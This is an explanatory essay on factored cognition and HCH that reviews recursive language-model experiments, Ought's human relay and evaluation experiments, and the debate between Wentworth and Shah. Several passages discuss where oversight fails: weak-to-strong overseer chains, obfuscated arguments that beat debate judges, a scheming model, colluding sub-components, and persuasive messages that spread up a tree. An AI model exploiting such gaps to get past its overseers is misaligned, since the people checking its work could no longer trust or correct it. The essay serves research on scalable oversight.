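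Deeper recursion did not help every model. As Zhang and colleagues increased the depth from zero to three, the score of Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, fell from 66 to 44 on the questions about code. The model often made syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on long problems built from smaller ones that depend on each other. With recursion, its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, and with hints about how to split the problems it reached 65.6%. The scores for separate subjects show how much depended on the hints:

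| | GPT-5.2 alone | With recursion | With recursion and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse with recursion than without it until it received hints about how to divide the problem. With the hints, it solved many more of the problems, so it could evidently do the sub-tasks. In another test, Zhang and colleagues found that the model often recovered from a bad first attempt at splitting a task, but the quality of that attempt still affected the result. Examples of good decompositions in the prompt helped even when they came from unrelated tasks.

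A call in this system can receive a large piece of text along with an explanation of why it matters. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter design that resembles Ought's Mosaic app. The model opens a separate context for a sub-problem, uses only what is in that context, and returns only its answer to the level above.

### Checking work by a stronger system

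None of these performance results required an overseer who was weaker than the system. Anyone who understands the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi can check a single move, but could also write a short program that solves the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow steps would make a system easier to audit and make it harder for its parts to collude. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by putting a dishonest model in the chain.

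*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a method in which a person checks a single model's answer over several rounds. The method's guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Both rates have to be measured for each application, and they may be high for open-ended reasoning. Ought's movie-review judges appear to have rejected about one sound step in five.

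Some recursive methods oversee a model without splitting up the work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), the judge reads a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique. This follows one line of criticism, much as debate does, and nobody has to solve every sub-problem. Another method uses a chain of overseers, in which a weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarises tests of this idea by Engels and colleagues (2025) in four settings, including debates and a search for hidden flaws in code. When the supervised system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, the chain succeeded less than 52% of the time. That is a large gap, since a chess player with the same advantage scores about 91%, but oversight might have to bridge larger ones. The results varied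 a lot between settings, with some favouring the overseer.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing methods would let people check the results of research on AI safety itself. One co-author, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, helped invent debate. In the paper's example, a group of AI systems produces evidence about whether the next model is "scheming", meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Someone then has to combine the evidence into one probability that it is scheming.

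Bowkis and colleagues object partly because some sub-tasks still need judgment, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a small, specially trained model is to a much more capable one. Experts disagree about such questions, and the people who check the work may be wrong about them in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting would help if each sub-task were easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question whether this is true of such research.

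The rest of the objection concerns how the answers fit together. Suppose scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first, and ten papers each provide evidence that favours "not scheming" by two to one. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming is about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about one in 20. Every paper could pass a careful check by someone who had read only that paper, and the combined estimate of one in a thousand would still be too low by a factor of about 50. A worker who sees only one part of the evidence can't discover that the other parts share its assumptions.

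Bowkis and colleagues propose testing methods on questions that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else. The specialist's verdict serves as the answer key, and the researchers measure how much a method helps non-specialists. This design is closer to the debate experiments with human judges than to decomposition experiments, which have mostly used puzzles and long documents.

### Which human difficulties came back

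Many of the delays in Ought's experiments came from using people. A model can read in seconds the notes that could take up a relay player's whole turn. Its abilities are the same from one call to the next, and it doesn't need several games to learn the format. Meyerson and colleagues could also request every move at least three times, for a total of over three million calls, far more than Ought could have asked of volunteers.

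Splitting tasks usually slowed people down but often improved models' results. This is partly because people lose the understanding they have built up when they hand over a puzzle, whereas a model working alone on a very long task tends to become less reliable as its context grows. Short, separate calls avoid this problem, though their advantage may shrink as models get better with long texts. Reppert and colleagues expected models trained only on final results to overtake decomposed systems unless the tools for building those systems improved. If that happens, people would have to choose decomposition because they can check it, despite its worse performance.

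Handing work over still causes some errors. In Checkers Jumping, the model lost pieces when it wrote down the position for the next call. But a fuller record or a look at the next few moves can often fix such mistakes, and either is much easier to provide than another ten minutes of a volunteer's time.

Other difficulties recurred in nearly the same form. Calls to the same model fail together on steps that are difficult for it, as Ought's judges did on the banned film. The book summaries also lost meaning that no single chunk contained, a problem Ought had already had with film reviews.

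Finding the decomposition remains the largest of these problems. Reppert and colleagues worked theirs out by hand over many rounds, with access to the correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues wrote that how widely their method applies depends on whether there are important problems for which nobody can find a suitable decomposition at reasonable cost. The same question is the main doubt about the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. Meyerson's group has begun to let models propose ways of splitting a task and vote on the proposals. They call the first results promising. Those results are for multiplying large numbers, a task that children already learn to split into steps at school.

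## What the failures show about whether HCH could work

John Wentworth got several details of the relay games wrong, but his 2022 argument hardly depends on them. He thought that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people already knew that people are bad at splitting up thinking, and that the games had only confirmed it. In his view, HCH would fail for the same reasons large bureaucracies do. Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, replied that a tree of copies differs from a bureaucracy in ways that matter. Most of the debate was about those differences, because neither Wentworth nor Shah had expected the games to go well.

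### The evidence from ordinary companies

Wentworth introduced his argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder. In his experience most bureaucrats want to help, so bad intentions can't be the main reason bureaucracies work badly. He blamed the scarcity of coordination and of people who can define a task clearly enough to hand it over.

One of Wentworth's examples was a business owner who knows what a contract is for but doesn't know the law, and so has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to end up with a much better contract than the two of them would together. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and he didn't think they had found a general solution.

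A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams blamed "leaky abstractions", descriptions that leave out details that later matter. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and come to share much of their knowledge. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the customer needs something slightly different. The commenter expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time. This argument is more relevant to HCH than complaints about big companies are, because it concerns how little time and context each person has.

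Another reader objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't. The reader said that basically all the start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator that sold or went public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads companies to hire, and he recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people have 100 times as many hours as one person. HCH depends on whether they can get as much done when each does only a small part of the work. The reader then wondered whether big companies, by definition, work on problems that people can split, which would make them a biased sample.

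A later commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people produce ten times as much as one. Iterated amplification can work with far smaller gains, but a larger group has to answer harder questions, not just more of the easy ones.

Wentworth agreed that people can split some problems well, citing production lines and competitive markets, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But to use HCH for alignment, people would have to split every sub-problem of alignment, and he thought that if there was even one they couldn't split without missing something crucial, it might ruin the result. If a plan has 1,000 independent sub-problems and people have a 99.9% chance of handling each one, they have only about a 37% chance of handling them all.

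This is a serious difficulty, although a sub-problem that nobody can split does no harm if one person can solve it in the time allowed. The tree might also include several plans. If five independent plans each have a 37% chance of working, at least one will work about 90% of the time. But somebody has to recognise which plans failed, and an answer that misses a crucial consideration may look just like one that doesn't.

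### How a tree of copies differs from a company

Dai named two differences between companies and HCH. Employees have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help, while copies of one person share her values. Employees are also expensive, so a company has to economise on coordinators, whereas HCH can add them almost for free. Dai's view came mostly from economic theories of why firms exist. In these theories, most inefficiencies arise only because participants want different things.

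Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same literature. He thought a major limit on organisations was credit assignment, or working out which decisions or people were responsible for a result. Employees have reasons to claim too much credit, but the information is hard to get even when they don't. The start-ups he had worked at had about 20 people who basically shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. In a tree, somebody who learns that the final answer is wrong has to find the bad sub-answer among thousands. Wentworth added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that copies of people would do the same.

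Another commenter supported him with a story about housemates who, early in the pandemic, spent hours each week negotiating which risks they could take. Then they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, which made most of the negotiation unnecessary. They already trusted each other to be honest, so the price helped by letting each person see how bad a risk would be for the others.

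Dai accepted that finding out such costs takes a lot of work, but thought a tree with unlimited free labour could do it. He was fairly sceptical about HCH himself, but objected that Wentworth was too confident and hadn't explained why shared goals and unlimited labour would still not be enough, a question that remained open. When someone else proposed using 90% or even 99% of the tree's labour for incentives, monitoring and training, Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work too, and that it looked about as hard as alignment itself.

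Shah also expected shared goals to help. He imagined each worker as a model that was only trying to do its task, without a typical employee's other desires. Wentworth asked why a model that imitates people would lack those desires. Shah agreed that someone would first have to produce such a model. He considered this the hard part, but a separate question from whether bureaucracies work. He added that even copies with ordinary human desires would have less office politics because they are identical. He also thought that outsiders impose rules on large organisations that they wouldn't impose on an HCH tree.

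They came closest to agreement on protocols, the rules for how workers divide tasks and report back. A company has to teach its protocol to every employee, so a complicated one takes more training as the company grows. HCH uses the same model everywhere, so its designers could spend years on one protocol and every copy would know it. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on protocols, they should be more central to the proposals, and testing them on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing some of this.

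Shah noted that if each worker can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, about ten billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived. He argued that such a tree could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He granted that things might change completely at an enormous scale, but said that people could defend almost any idea that way. Shah then agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones. He had raised the tree's size mainly as a reason to distrust intuitions about what a tree could never do.

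### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Wentworth's most specific objection was that persuasive messages can travel up the tree whether or not they are true. A worker far down the tree ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is convincing, the worker above passes it on. A huge tree produces many such messages, and the ones people find hardest to ignore reach the top. This can happen even if everyone means well.

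A rough model shows when this becomes serious. Take the tree of just over a million people in which everyone above the bottom layer has 100 helpers. Suppose one in 10,000 people in the bottom layer writes such a message, and half of those who read one pass it on. Then 100 people write one, and about 25 of the messages reach the top, because two readers have to pass each one on. Each extra layer multiplies the number of writers by 100 but only halves the chance that a message reaches the top. So the problem grows with depth whenever more than one reader in 100 passes these messages on.

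A shared protocol could lower that fraction by telling every copy to discard anything that doesn't answer the question it asked. But the copies share blind spots, so a message that gets past one will probably get past most of them. When a reader asked whether regular experiments would help, Wentworth said they would make him a lot more optimistic, since the tree could then check claims against the world.

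Shah thought selection among messages was a real concern and might become a major problem. But he didn't know of good evidence from real organisations that it was bad enough to make teams not worth having.

By the end, Shah thought a coalition of copies of himself would do much better than one, provided they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. He found a giant number harder to picture but expected it to go fine. Wentworth also thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he would alone, but that they wouldn't use very many copies. He imagined that his copies would refuse to work as a tree, though a larger number might do well as a society with small teams, forums and bounties. The two disagreed about whether a great many copies with a few minutes each would beat a few.

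### Shah's forecast

Shah had written down his expectations for relay before anyone played it. He was responding to Shlegeris's example, a Project Euler problem about cubes. The digits of 41063625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56623104 and 66430125. The problem asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve it, but was 75% confident he could within five hours.

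Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone. If he also needed five hours, that meant over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players with ten minutes each. His intuition was that the players would never solve the problem unless one of them was an expert who could do it in a single turn. He warned that he wasn't properly imagining the strategies players might develop, though he expected these to take a long time.

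The exception for experts matters here because the problem has a short solution. A program can sort each cube's digits and look for five cubes that give the same result. All three cubes above become 01234566. A player who thought of this could plausibly finish in ten minutes, and the slowdown would then be weak evidence about the effect of splitting up the work.

For a problem that would take one person 45 minutes, Shah was more hopeful and quite unsure about the slowdown. He thought the fifth player might ignore what the first four had written, work out the answer and leave later players to write the code. The relay problems were about this long, so this forecast is the more relevant one, and the games didn't test the prediction of a slowdown above 50. Shah was right that relay would be difficult. If the participant who spoke to Wentworth remembered correctly, Shah was also close to right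 about a player ignoring everyone else's notes.

The result changed neither Wentworth's nor Shah's opinion of HCH, but for different reasons. Wentworth already considered HCH hopeless, so another failure could hardly lower his opinion. Shah thought that strangers with ten minutes each would struggle even if HCH could work. People can learn a lot from a failure they expected, but only if that failure would have been much less likely had the idea been right.

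### How far a failure should lower belief

The rule for updating a belief makes this precise. In terms of odds, it is

odds after failure = odds before × P(failure if HCH is feasible) / P(failure if it isn't)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the failure is weak evidence, however badly the experiment went.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that HCH is feasible. They plan a very difficult experiment, which would fail 90% of the time if HCH is feasible and 99% of the time if it isn't. (All of these numbers are invented.) The chance that HCH is feasible and the experiment fails is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The chance that HCH isn't feasible and the experiment fails is 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693. After a failure, the belief should be

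0.27 / (0.27 + 0.693) ≈ 0.28

A success would raise it to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.007) ≈ 0.81. But they should expect a success less than 4% of the time, so they will most likely see a failure and barely change their mind.

Now suppose they choose a task that a feasible HCH ought to handle more often than not:

| | Fails if HCH is feasible | Fails if it isn't | Belief after failure | Belief after success |
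|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult task | 90% | 99% | 28% | 81% |
| More moderate task | 40% | 95% | 15% | 84% |

About nine independent failures on very difficult tasks would lower belief as much as one failure on the moderate task. In practice it would take more, because the failures wouldn't be independent. If inexperience explains why one group of volunteers failed, it probably explains why the next group did too.

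Shah thought that Ought had mostly chosen difficult experiments, whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would imply that factored cognition doesn't work. This was why Ought talked about tasks like having people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks and doubted that Ought did either. From early on, Ought had discussed ways to get much larger trees, such as automating some of the decomposition or storing strategies for reuse.

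A reader suggested to Shah that his view implied iterated amplification could work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with human participants, and Shah agreed. That position is consistent, but it means no affordable experiment with people can count against iterated amplification. Anyone who holds this view has to look elsewhere for evidence that could change their mind.

Goldhaber also had clearer plans for what to do if relay succeeded than if it failed. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, he explained that if groups had found the problems easy, Ought might have gone on to hold competitions between teams to develop the best strategies. He learned little about factored cognition from the failure.

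### What each experiment counts against

"HCH could work" can mean that untrained people with ten minutes each can already do the job, that a small tree of practised people can, or just that some tree could, with no limit on its size or on the time spent designing its protocol. The oversight proposals depend only on the last claim, which is the hardest to test.

The relay games are strong evidence against the claim that untrained strangers can solve these puzzles about as efficiently as one person. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that results this bad had a 10% chance if the claim were true and a 95% chance if it were false. A 30% belief in the claim would then fall to 4%. The same results might lower a 30% belief in HCH only to 28%, because the games didn't use a tree and several of the likely causes of failure had little to do with splitting up the work.

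The games may not have been a failure by the standard of iterated amplification, which needs a group to do better than one of its members would under the same time limit. A single player would rarely solve a 20-to-90-minute problem in ten minutes, and the relay teams solved four. But luck could also explain this, since 281 turns would produce about four solutions if one turn in 70 went to someone who could solve the puzzle alone, and Ought never measured how often that happened. The bug that remained after 41 players is more worrying for trees in general, because copies of one careful person might also keep trusting a program that none of them has time to check.

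The SAT sessions did use a tree, and the participants knew the research. They took about 12 times as long as one person, which is evidence against small trees as a practical way to answer reading questions. It is only weak evidence against HCH, where speed matters little and the relevant comparison is with one person who has 90 seconds. The sessions also left out much of what might make a large tree work. Ought expected factored cognition to depend critically on reasoning about how to run the tree, such as which question to show a particular person next, but a group of seven to ten people has little use for such reasoning.

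The album-review games gave no success rate, so they can't support a calculation like the ones above. The failure to answer one question in more than two months is evidence that a small group can't explore a whole tree of arguments by hand. HCH doesn't have to run on a small group, so this mattered mainly for Ought's choice of experiments.

The movie-review experiment was partly a success, since quotes and arguments did help Ought's judges. But the second layer of argument produced no clear gain, and for this negative result we can calculate the likelihood ratio instead of inventing one. Suppose the extra layer raised accuracy by ten percentage points. With about 50 claims, and treating the two sets of judgments as independent, the experiment would still fail to show a clear gain about 82% of the time. If the layer made no difference, it would fail to show one about 97.5% of the time. Someone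 who began with even odds between these two possibilities should end up about 46% confident that the layer helps.

So the failures only slightly weaken the claim that small trees of arguments become more reliable with depth. The best evidence against trees of any size is the paragraph about Ruth, but Ought didn't test whether people higher up a tree could reconstruct the paragraph's meaning.

The physics debates at OpenAI are the most informative failure because the researchers could explain why obfuscated arguments work. Inexperience or bad software doesn't account for the problem, and more practice would help the dishonest side as well. Better physicists might have found the mistakes in the physics arguments, but they couldn't have factored RSA-2048. The result weakens support for the claim that honest debaters reliably win under the 2020 rules. It also counts against any form of oversight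 that trusts an argument after checking only one path through it. It is much weaker evidence about an HCH that can work through the whole tree.

The two reading experiments by Parrish and colleagues gave firmer results on a narrower question. They weaken the case for short written debates in which judges can't question the writers or ask for another round. Neither experiment divided a problem among workers, so they provide little evidence about trees of workers.

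Language models have since completed very long chains of small steps, which makes it harder to argue that a long chain must fail. In most of these cases, people supplied the decomposition. Wentworth doubted whether people could find a decomposition for every sub-problem that matters, and success on puzzles with known procedures doesn't show that they can.

### An experiment whose failure would count

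A failed experiment can be strong evidence against HCH only if people who believe in HCH would have expected it to succeed. Shah's comments suggest some conditions for expecting success. He said he would have been significantly more optimistic about relay if each player had 30 minutes, even on harder problems. He also wanted the copies to have time to learn a protocol and change it. So the participants should practise together for months, revise their methods until an agreed date, and first show that they can solve similar problems alone.

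The tasks could be ones that a participant usually finishes in three hours but almost never in 30 minutes. Some should be mathematical and others practical, since Wentworth was already more hopeful about mathematics. Someone outside the experiment would hold the correct answers. The researchers would compare one half-hour turn with trees of ten turns and 100 turns. A tree of 100 turns has 50 hours, so it could take 16 times as long as one person and still finish. A separate group would get the same number of turns without questions or notes from others, to show how many problems a lucky or gifted individual solves alone.

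Before the first task, supporters and critics would write down how likely they thought each result was if HCH is feasible and if it isn't. This would stop either side from deciding afterwards that they had expected the outcome. Scientists call this kind of practice preregistration, and one of Wentworth's readers had asked what it would look like in alignment research.

The worst result for HCH would be if trees of 100 turns did no better than trees of ten, and neither beat the people who worked without notes. If this result had a 20% chance of occurring when HCH is feasible and a 90% chance when it isn't, a 30% belief that HCH is feasible would fall to 9%. A steady improvement with size would count equally against Wentworth's prediction that larger groups would do worse, and on the same numbers it would raise the 30% belief to 77%.

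With 100 tasks at each size, the trees alone would take about 5,500 hours, more than 100 times as long as the relay games. Stuhlmüller also thought larger experiments would be necessary over time, perhaps on a purpose-built platform.

A supporter could still reply that the gains begin only in trees far larger than 100 turns. No experiment with people can rule this out for HCH as an idealised tree. The reply is much weaker for iterated amplification, because training starts with one person and a few weak helpers, and each round has to improve on the one before. A method that helped only in enormous trees would fail in the early rounds.

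## What researchers did after the results

Ought never published an experiment close to that scale. It stopped testing decomposition on people around the end of 2019 and then built a tool for forecasters. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do more theoretical research. These dates only partly support the conclusion that the experiments failed and the researchers gave up.

### The end of the human experiments

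The results changed Ought's methods while the experiments were still going on. Ought moved from producing answers to judging them, partly because of the size of the trees. After months of album-review games, it became convinced that good strategies wouldn't emerge just because people wanted to win. Ought wrote in October 2019 that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on strategies, and that a background in probability and logic helped. Its own staff would now do this, starting with single-layer trees.

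Ought later wrote that it had wrapped up factored evaluation at the end of 2019. Only about two months earlier, it had announced plans that suggested the work would continue. It was building Mosaic2, a more flexible app that could run debates as well as both kinds of factored cognition, and was looking for someone to lead its engineers. It had also recruited ten academics to review its experiments. The movie-review report, published in January 2020, listed many improvements for next time, but the experiments had apparently already ended.

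The improved version doesn't appear in Ought's records. On Ought's *Updates* page, the next entry after the movie-review report announces $3.8 million in donations, so Ought probably didn't stop for lack of money. The entry after that is about forecasting. Ought's list of its factored cognition work has nothing between January 2020 and September 2022, when Ought released software for chaining calls to language models. Ought had called the comparison between shallow and deeper arguments one of the most interesting pieces of follow-up work, but the only published result is still the first, inconclusive one.

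### From forecasts to research papers

Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) described Elicit as a tool for forecasts that depend on human judgment, such as whether a project will launch on time. Users could break a question into parts and attach probabilities and notes to them. People did most of the thinking at first, but Ought hoped that language models would eventually suggest a complete decomposition for the user to accept or reject. It also hoped that users could check parts of the reasoning even when they couldn't evaluate all of it.

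This was close to the aim of factored evaluation, except that one person could now see the whole question. After two years of experiments, Ought still described factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven" approaches that it would probably need to go beyond human performance.

In December 2020, Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, published *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, a post inviting people to try the assistant. Ought then moved from forecasts to academic papers, because it had found that the hard part of many forecasts was the research behind them, which better forecasting software didn't help with. By August 2022, Ought had ten staff, and about 10,000 people used Elicit each month.

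That month Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, described Elicit's design as "an implementation of factored cognition". In one example, the system could split the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind (neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting which treatment) into simpler questions, down to whether a single paragraph mentioned a placebo.

A developer can work out this chain of questions once and reuse it for thousands of trials. Relay players had to find a new decomposition for every puzzle, with ten minutes each. Elicit could therefore be a successful use of decomposition without showing whether people can split up problems they haven't seen before.

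In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Three independent board members decided to sell it Ought's intellectual property: Christiano, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, who had co-written the relay report. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which had raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month. Ought kept a stake and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit became profitable. The spin-off is still the newest entry on Ought's list of updates.

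### Ought's own account of what it learned

Someone at the 2022 session asked why Ought was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Ought answered partly by describing its human experiments, in which choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed to depend heavily on the task and seemed unlikely to hold up in real use. With a product in mind, Ought had a better idea of which tasks mattered.

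According to Ought, the problem was that it couldn't interpret the failures. If it had found a task that nobody could split, or a method that clearly worked, it would have known what to do next. Ought gave this explanation more than two years after the experiments ended, when it also had a product to justify, so the original decision may have been less clear-cut. But Goldhaber had said much the same about relay, which wasn't tied to a product.

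Ought admitted that building a product made some of the research harder. Sometimes the best way to improve Elicit might be to use a larger model, which would teach Ought nothing about decomposition. Ought also worried about using decomposition where it wasn't needed. The models of 2022 were "barely capable enough" to stand in for crowdworkers, so a failure could still be due to the model instead of the method.

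### Whether language models would have ended the trials anyway

Perhaps researchers would have switched to language models as soon as they could, whatever the results. Ought had always regarded its participants as temporary. In October 2019 it wrote that it used people mainly because machine learning wasn't advanced enough for open-ended reasoning, and that it planned to automate their work.

Ought had already tried using GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, to break down questions. One system split up compound questions, such as which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended is the newest, searched Google for each part and combined the results. It got about 30% of them right. Ought also trained a model to break down estimates, such as the total weight of all the world's beards, and its steps matched those of people 15% of the time. Ought considered this weak evidence that the approach was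 promising. A year later, it wrote that human work was too expensive for the scale it wanted.

Even a great success with volunteers in 2019 would probably have led to experiments with models soon afterwards. But OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, about half a year after Ought says it had finished its experiments with people, so its release can explain what Ought did next much better than why it stopped when it did. Ought may have expected better models to arrive, but its plans from October 2019 included a new app for experiments with people, which suggests that it expected to need human participants for more than another two months.

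Human trials also continued elsewhere after language models arrived. New York University's debate experiments ran until 2023 with students, who were better debaters than GPT-4. Models could perform sub-tasks with little human effort, but researchers still had to test whether human judges could tell good arguments from bad ones.

The most likely explanation is that slow and unclear results made Ought willing to stop the experiments, and GPT-3 then made restarting them much less attractive. No dated statement from Ought proves this.

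### Christiano's fallback plan

Wentworth recalled that in the summer of 2019, Christiano told him about an upcoming Ought experiment. Wentworth asked what the fallback plan was if it failed, and Christiano's answer was basically "back to more foundational research".

Relay was over by then, and the album-review games were under way. The movie-review experiment fits best, since Ought reported it the following January and its plans from October 2019 describe similar work. If this is the experiment they discussed, Wentworth's prediction that it would "fail completely" was wrong, because the quotes and arguments did help the judges. Alternatively, he may have combined the conversation with a story about relay that he heard at another time.

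Christiano continued to support Ought despite the earlier disappointments. On 25 July 2019, nearly seven months after Ought published the relay numbers, he posted an appeal for people to help it. He called it "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment" and donated money himself. So many people then applied to take part in experiments that Ought had to take down the advertisement temporarily.

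According to TIME, Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and left four years later to set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, he was working there on ways to align future systems. Wentworth saw this as Christiano carrying out his fallback plan and gave him credit for it. That may be right, but the evidence is one person's memory of a private conversation three years earlier. Even if the memory is accurate, a plan for failure doesn't show that failure caused the move. Christiano's short biography lists his jobs but not his reasons for changing them.

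If any human experiment pushed him towards theory, it was more likely the physics debates than Ought's work. The debates had given theorists a precise problem to work on, which he and Barnes published in December 2020, and he left OpenAI the next year. But this is a guess based on the timing.

Christiano later became technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and then at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is now executive director of ARC again and still advises the centre. One ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, has said that ARC currently plans to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analysing the model's internal structure. Testing alone can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random test inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. ARC wants to calculate the rate from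 the model's weights, with help from a record of how structure formed during training, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

ARC still breaks something large into pieces, but the pieces are now parts of a neural network. An ARC researcher points out that many neurons together can be deceptive even though a single neuron can't, so the pieces must not only be simple but also be unable to combine to produce a bad result. This resembles the worry that an argument may be misleading as a whole even when every step looks fine.

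The plan also needs to define good behaviour with a mathematical function that scores what the model does, even if nobody could compute that function in practice. An idealised tree of people who judge answers could in principle be such a function. The researcher prefers the more modest idea that the AI should keep its user safe and leave hard questions to the user's later judgment. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's work. ARC has therefore mostly postponed the question that HCH was meant to answer, and its change of subject is only weak evidence that HCH can't answer it.

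### Who carried on and what newcomers learned

At the 2022 session, someone asked whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition. Ought was "not sure", but said Wentworth had implied that new researchers were interested. Wentworth had mentioned them as a problem, because he thought they were heading for a dead end. Ought then named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind as people who wanted to work on factored cognition. The next month Ought held an open meeting about its work with models, partly to save other researchers "time and mistakes".

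Some of the interest had shifted to "sandwiching", a test the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in about 2021. In sandwiching, people without expert knowledge use a model to try to match the work of experts. One of Wentworth's readers explained that the non-experts can use any method, while the researchers withhold the correct answers and use them to measure the result. Researchers can try several methods on the same task, which avoids some of Ought's difficulty in interpreting failures. Wentworth expected these experiments to go badly too, but hoped that newcomers would run them and find out for themselves.

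He thought more newcomers came through the AGI Safety Fundamentals course than by any other route. When he last checked, in 2022, it had a whole section on splitting up problems but, as far as he knew, didn't mention Ought's experiment. It included two papers with reasonable results, in which the researchers had chosen tasks that were easy to split and written the decomposition themselves. That description would fit the toy problems from the first amplification paper and OpenAI's book summaries. A student who read only work like this could easily conclude that decomposition is mostly a matter of training a model, even though people had struggled to find the decomposition in the first place.

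Wentworth's complaint concerns the reading list he saw, and courses change their lists often. The way Ought published the relay result also made it easy to miss. The first numbers appeared in a general progress update, and the full account, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, came 20 months after the last game because an exploratory experiment "wasn't a priority to write up".

The people closest to relay used what they had learned mainly for other things. The player who had opened the ten-page document said the games had changed how they kept notes on their own projects. Goldhaber used some of the ideas in templates for group forecasting.

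Byun, writing as jungofthewon, told Wentworth that people could trade real-world examples for and against decomposition forever. She was more interested in how the field could get better at learning from results, and she asked what preregistration would look like. The relay experiment supported only a fairly narrow lesson. A course that presented it as proof that HCH can't work would have misled its students, but a student planning to repeat it could have learned from the write-up how to design a better experiment.

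## When a likely failure is worth funding

Christiano presumably knew how relay had gone when he asked LessWrong readers to support Ought in July 2019, because his appeal linked to the update with the numbers. He still called Ought the main AI safety project he donated to, and probably the best place to put an extra dollar. He also told readers that he sat on its board. He wanted factored evaluation to be working well at scale before machine-learning systems were powerful enough to take part, and he expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme substantially "(or totally reject it)". Rejecting it in 2019 would waste some money and a few years of work, but having to reject it later, "when there is less room for error", could do far more harm.

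### What Ought cost and who paid

Christiano put Ought's spending at about $1 million a year. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week. At the advertised wage of $25 an hour, that comes to about $195,000 a year, or a fifth of the budget. Most of the money probably went to the people who designed the experiments and built the software, so a failed experiment cost much more than its participants' wages.

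Ought's largest backer in the years of the human experiments was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. It made its first grant, of $525,000, in May 2018, four months before the first relay game. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Ought — General Support (2018)*. It considered this kind of research important and neglected, and it trusted the judgment of its adviser Christiano, who was excited by the plan. It also thought Stuhlmüller was ready to notice problems and adjust, and it saw "minor indications" that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator. These are mostly reasons to back a team and a topic, and they give little indication of how likely people are to succeed at splitting up hard thinking.

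Open Philanthropy followed this with $1 million over two years in November 2019. According to its *Ought — General Support (2020)*, a committee then set a third grant at $1,593,333 by combining its members' judgments. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the grant in its own *Ought — General Support (2020)* as $1,333,333, made in January 2020. The other $260,000 matches a contribution from Effective Giving and the donor Ben Delo that Ought (2020) mentioned when announcing its $3.8 million in donations.

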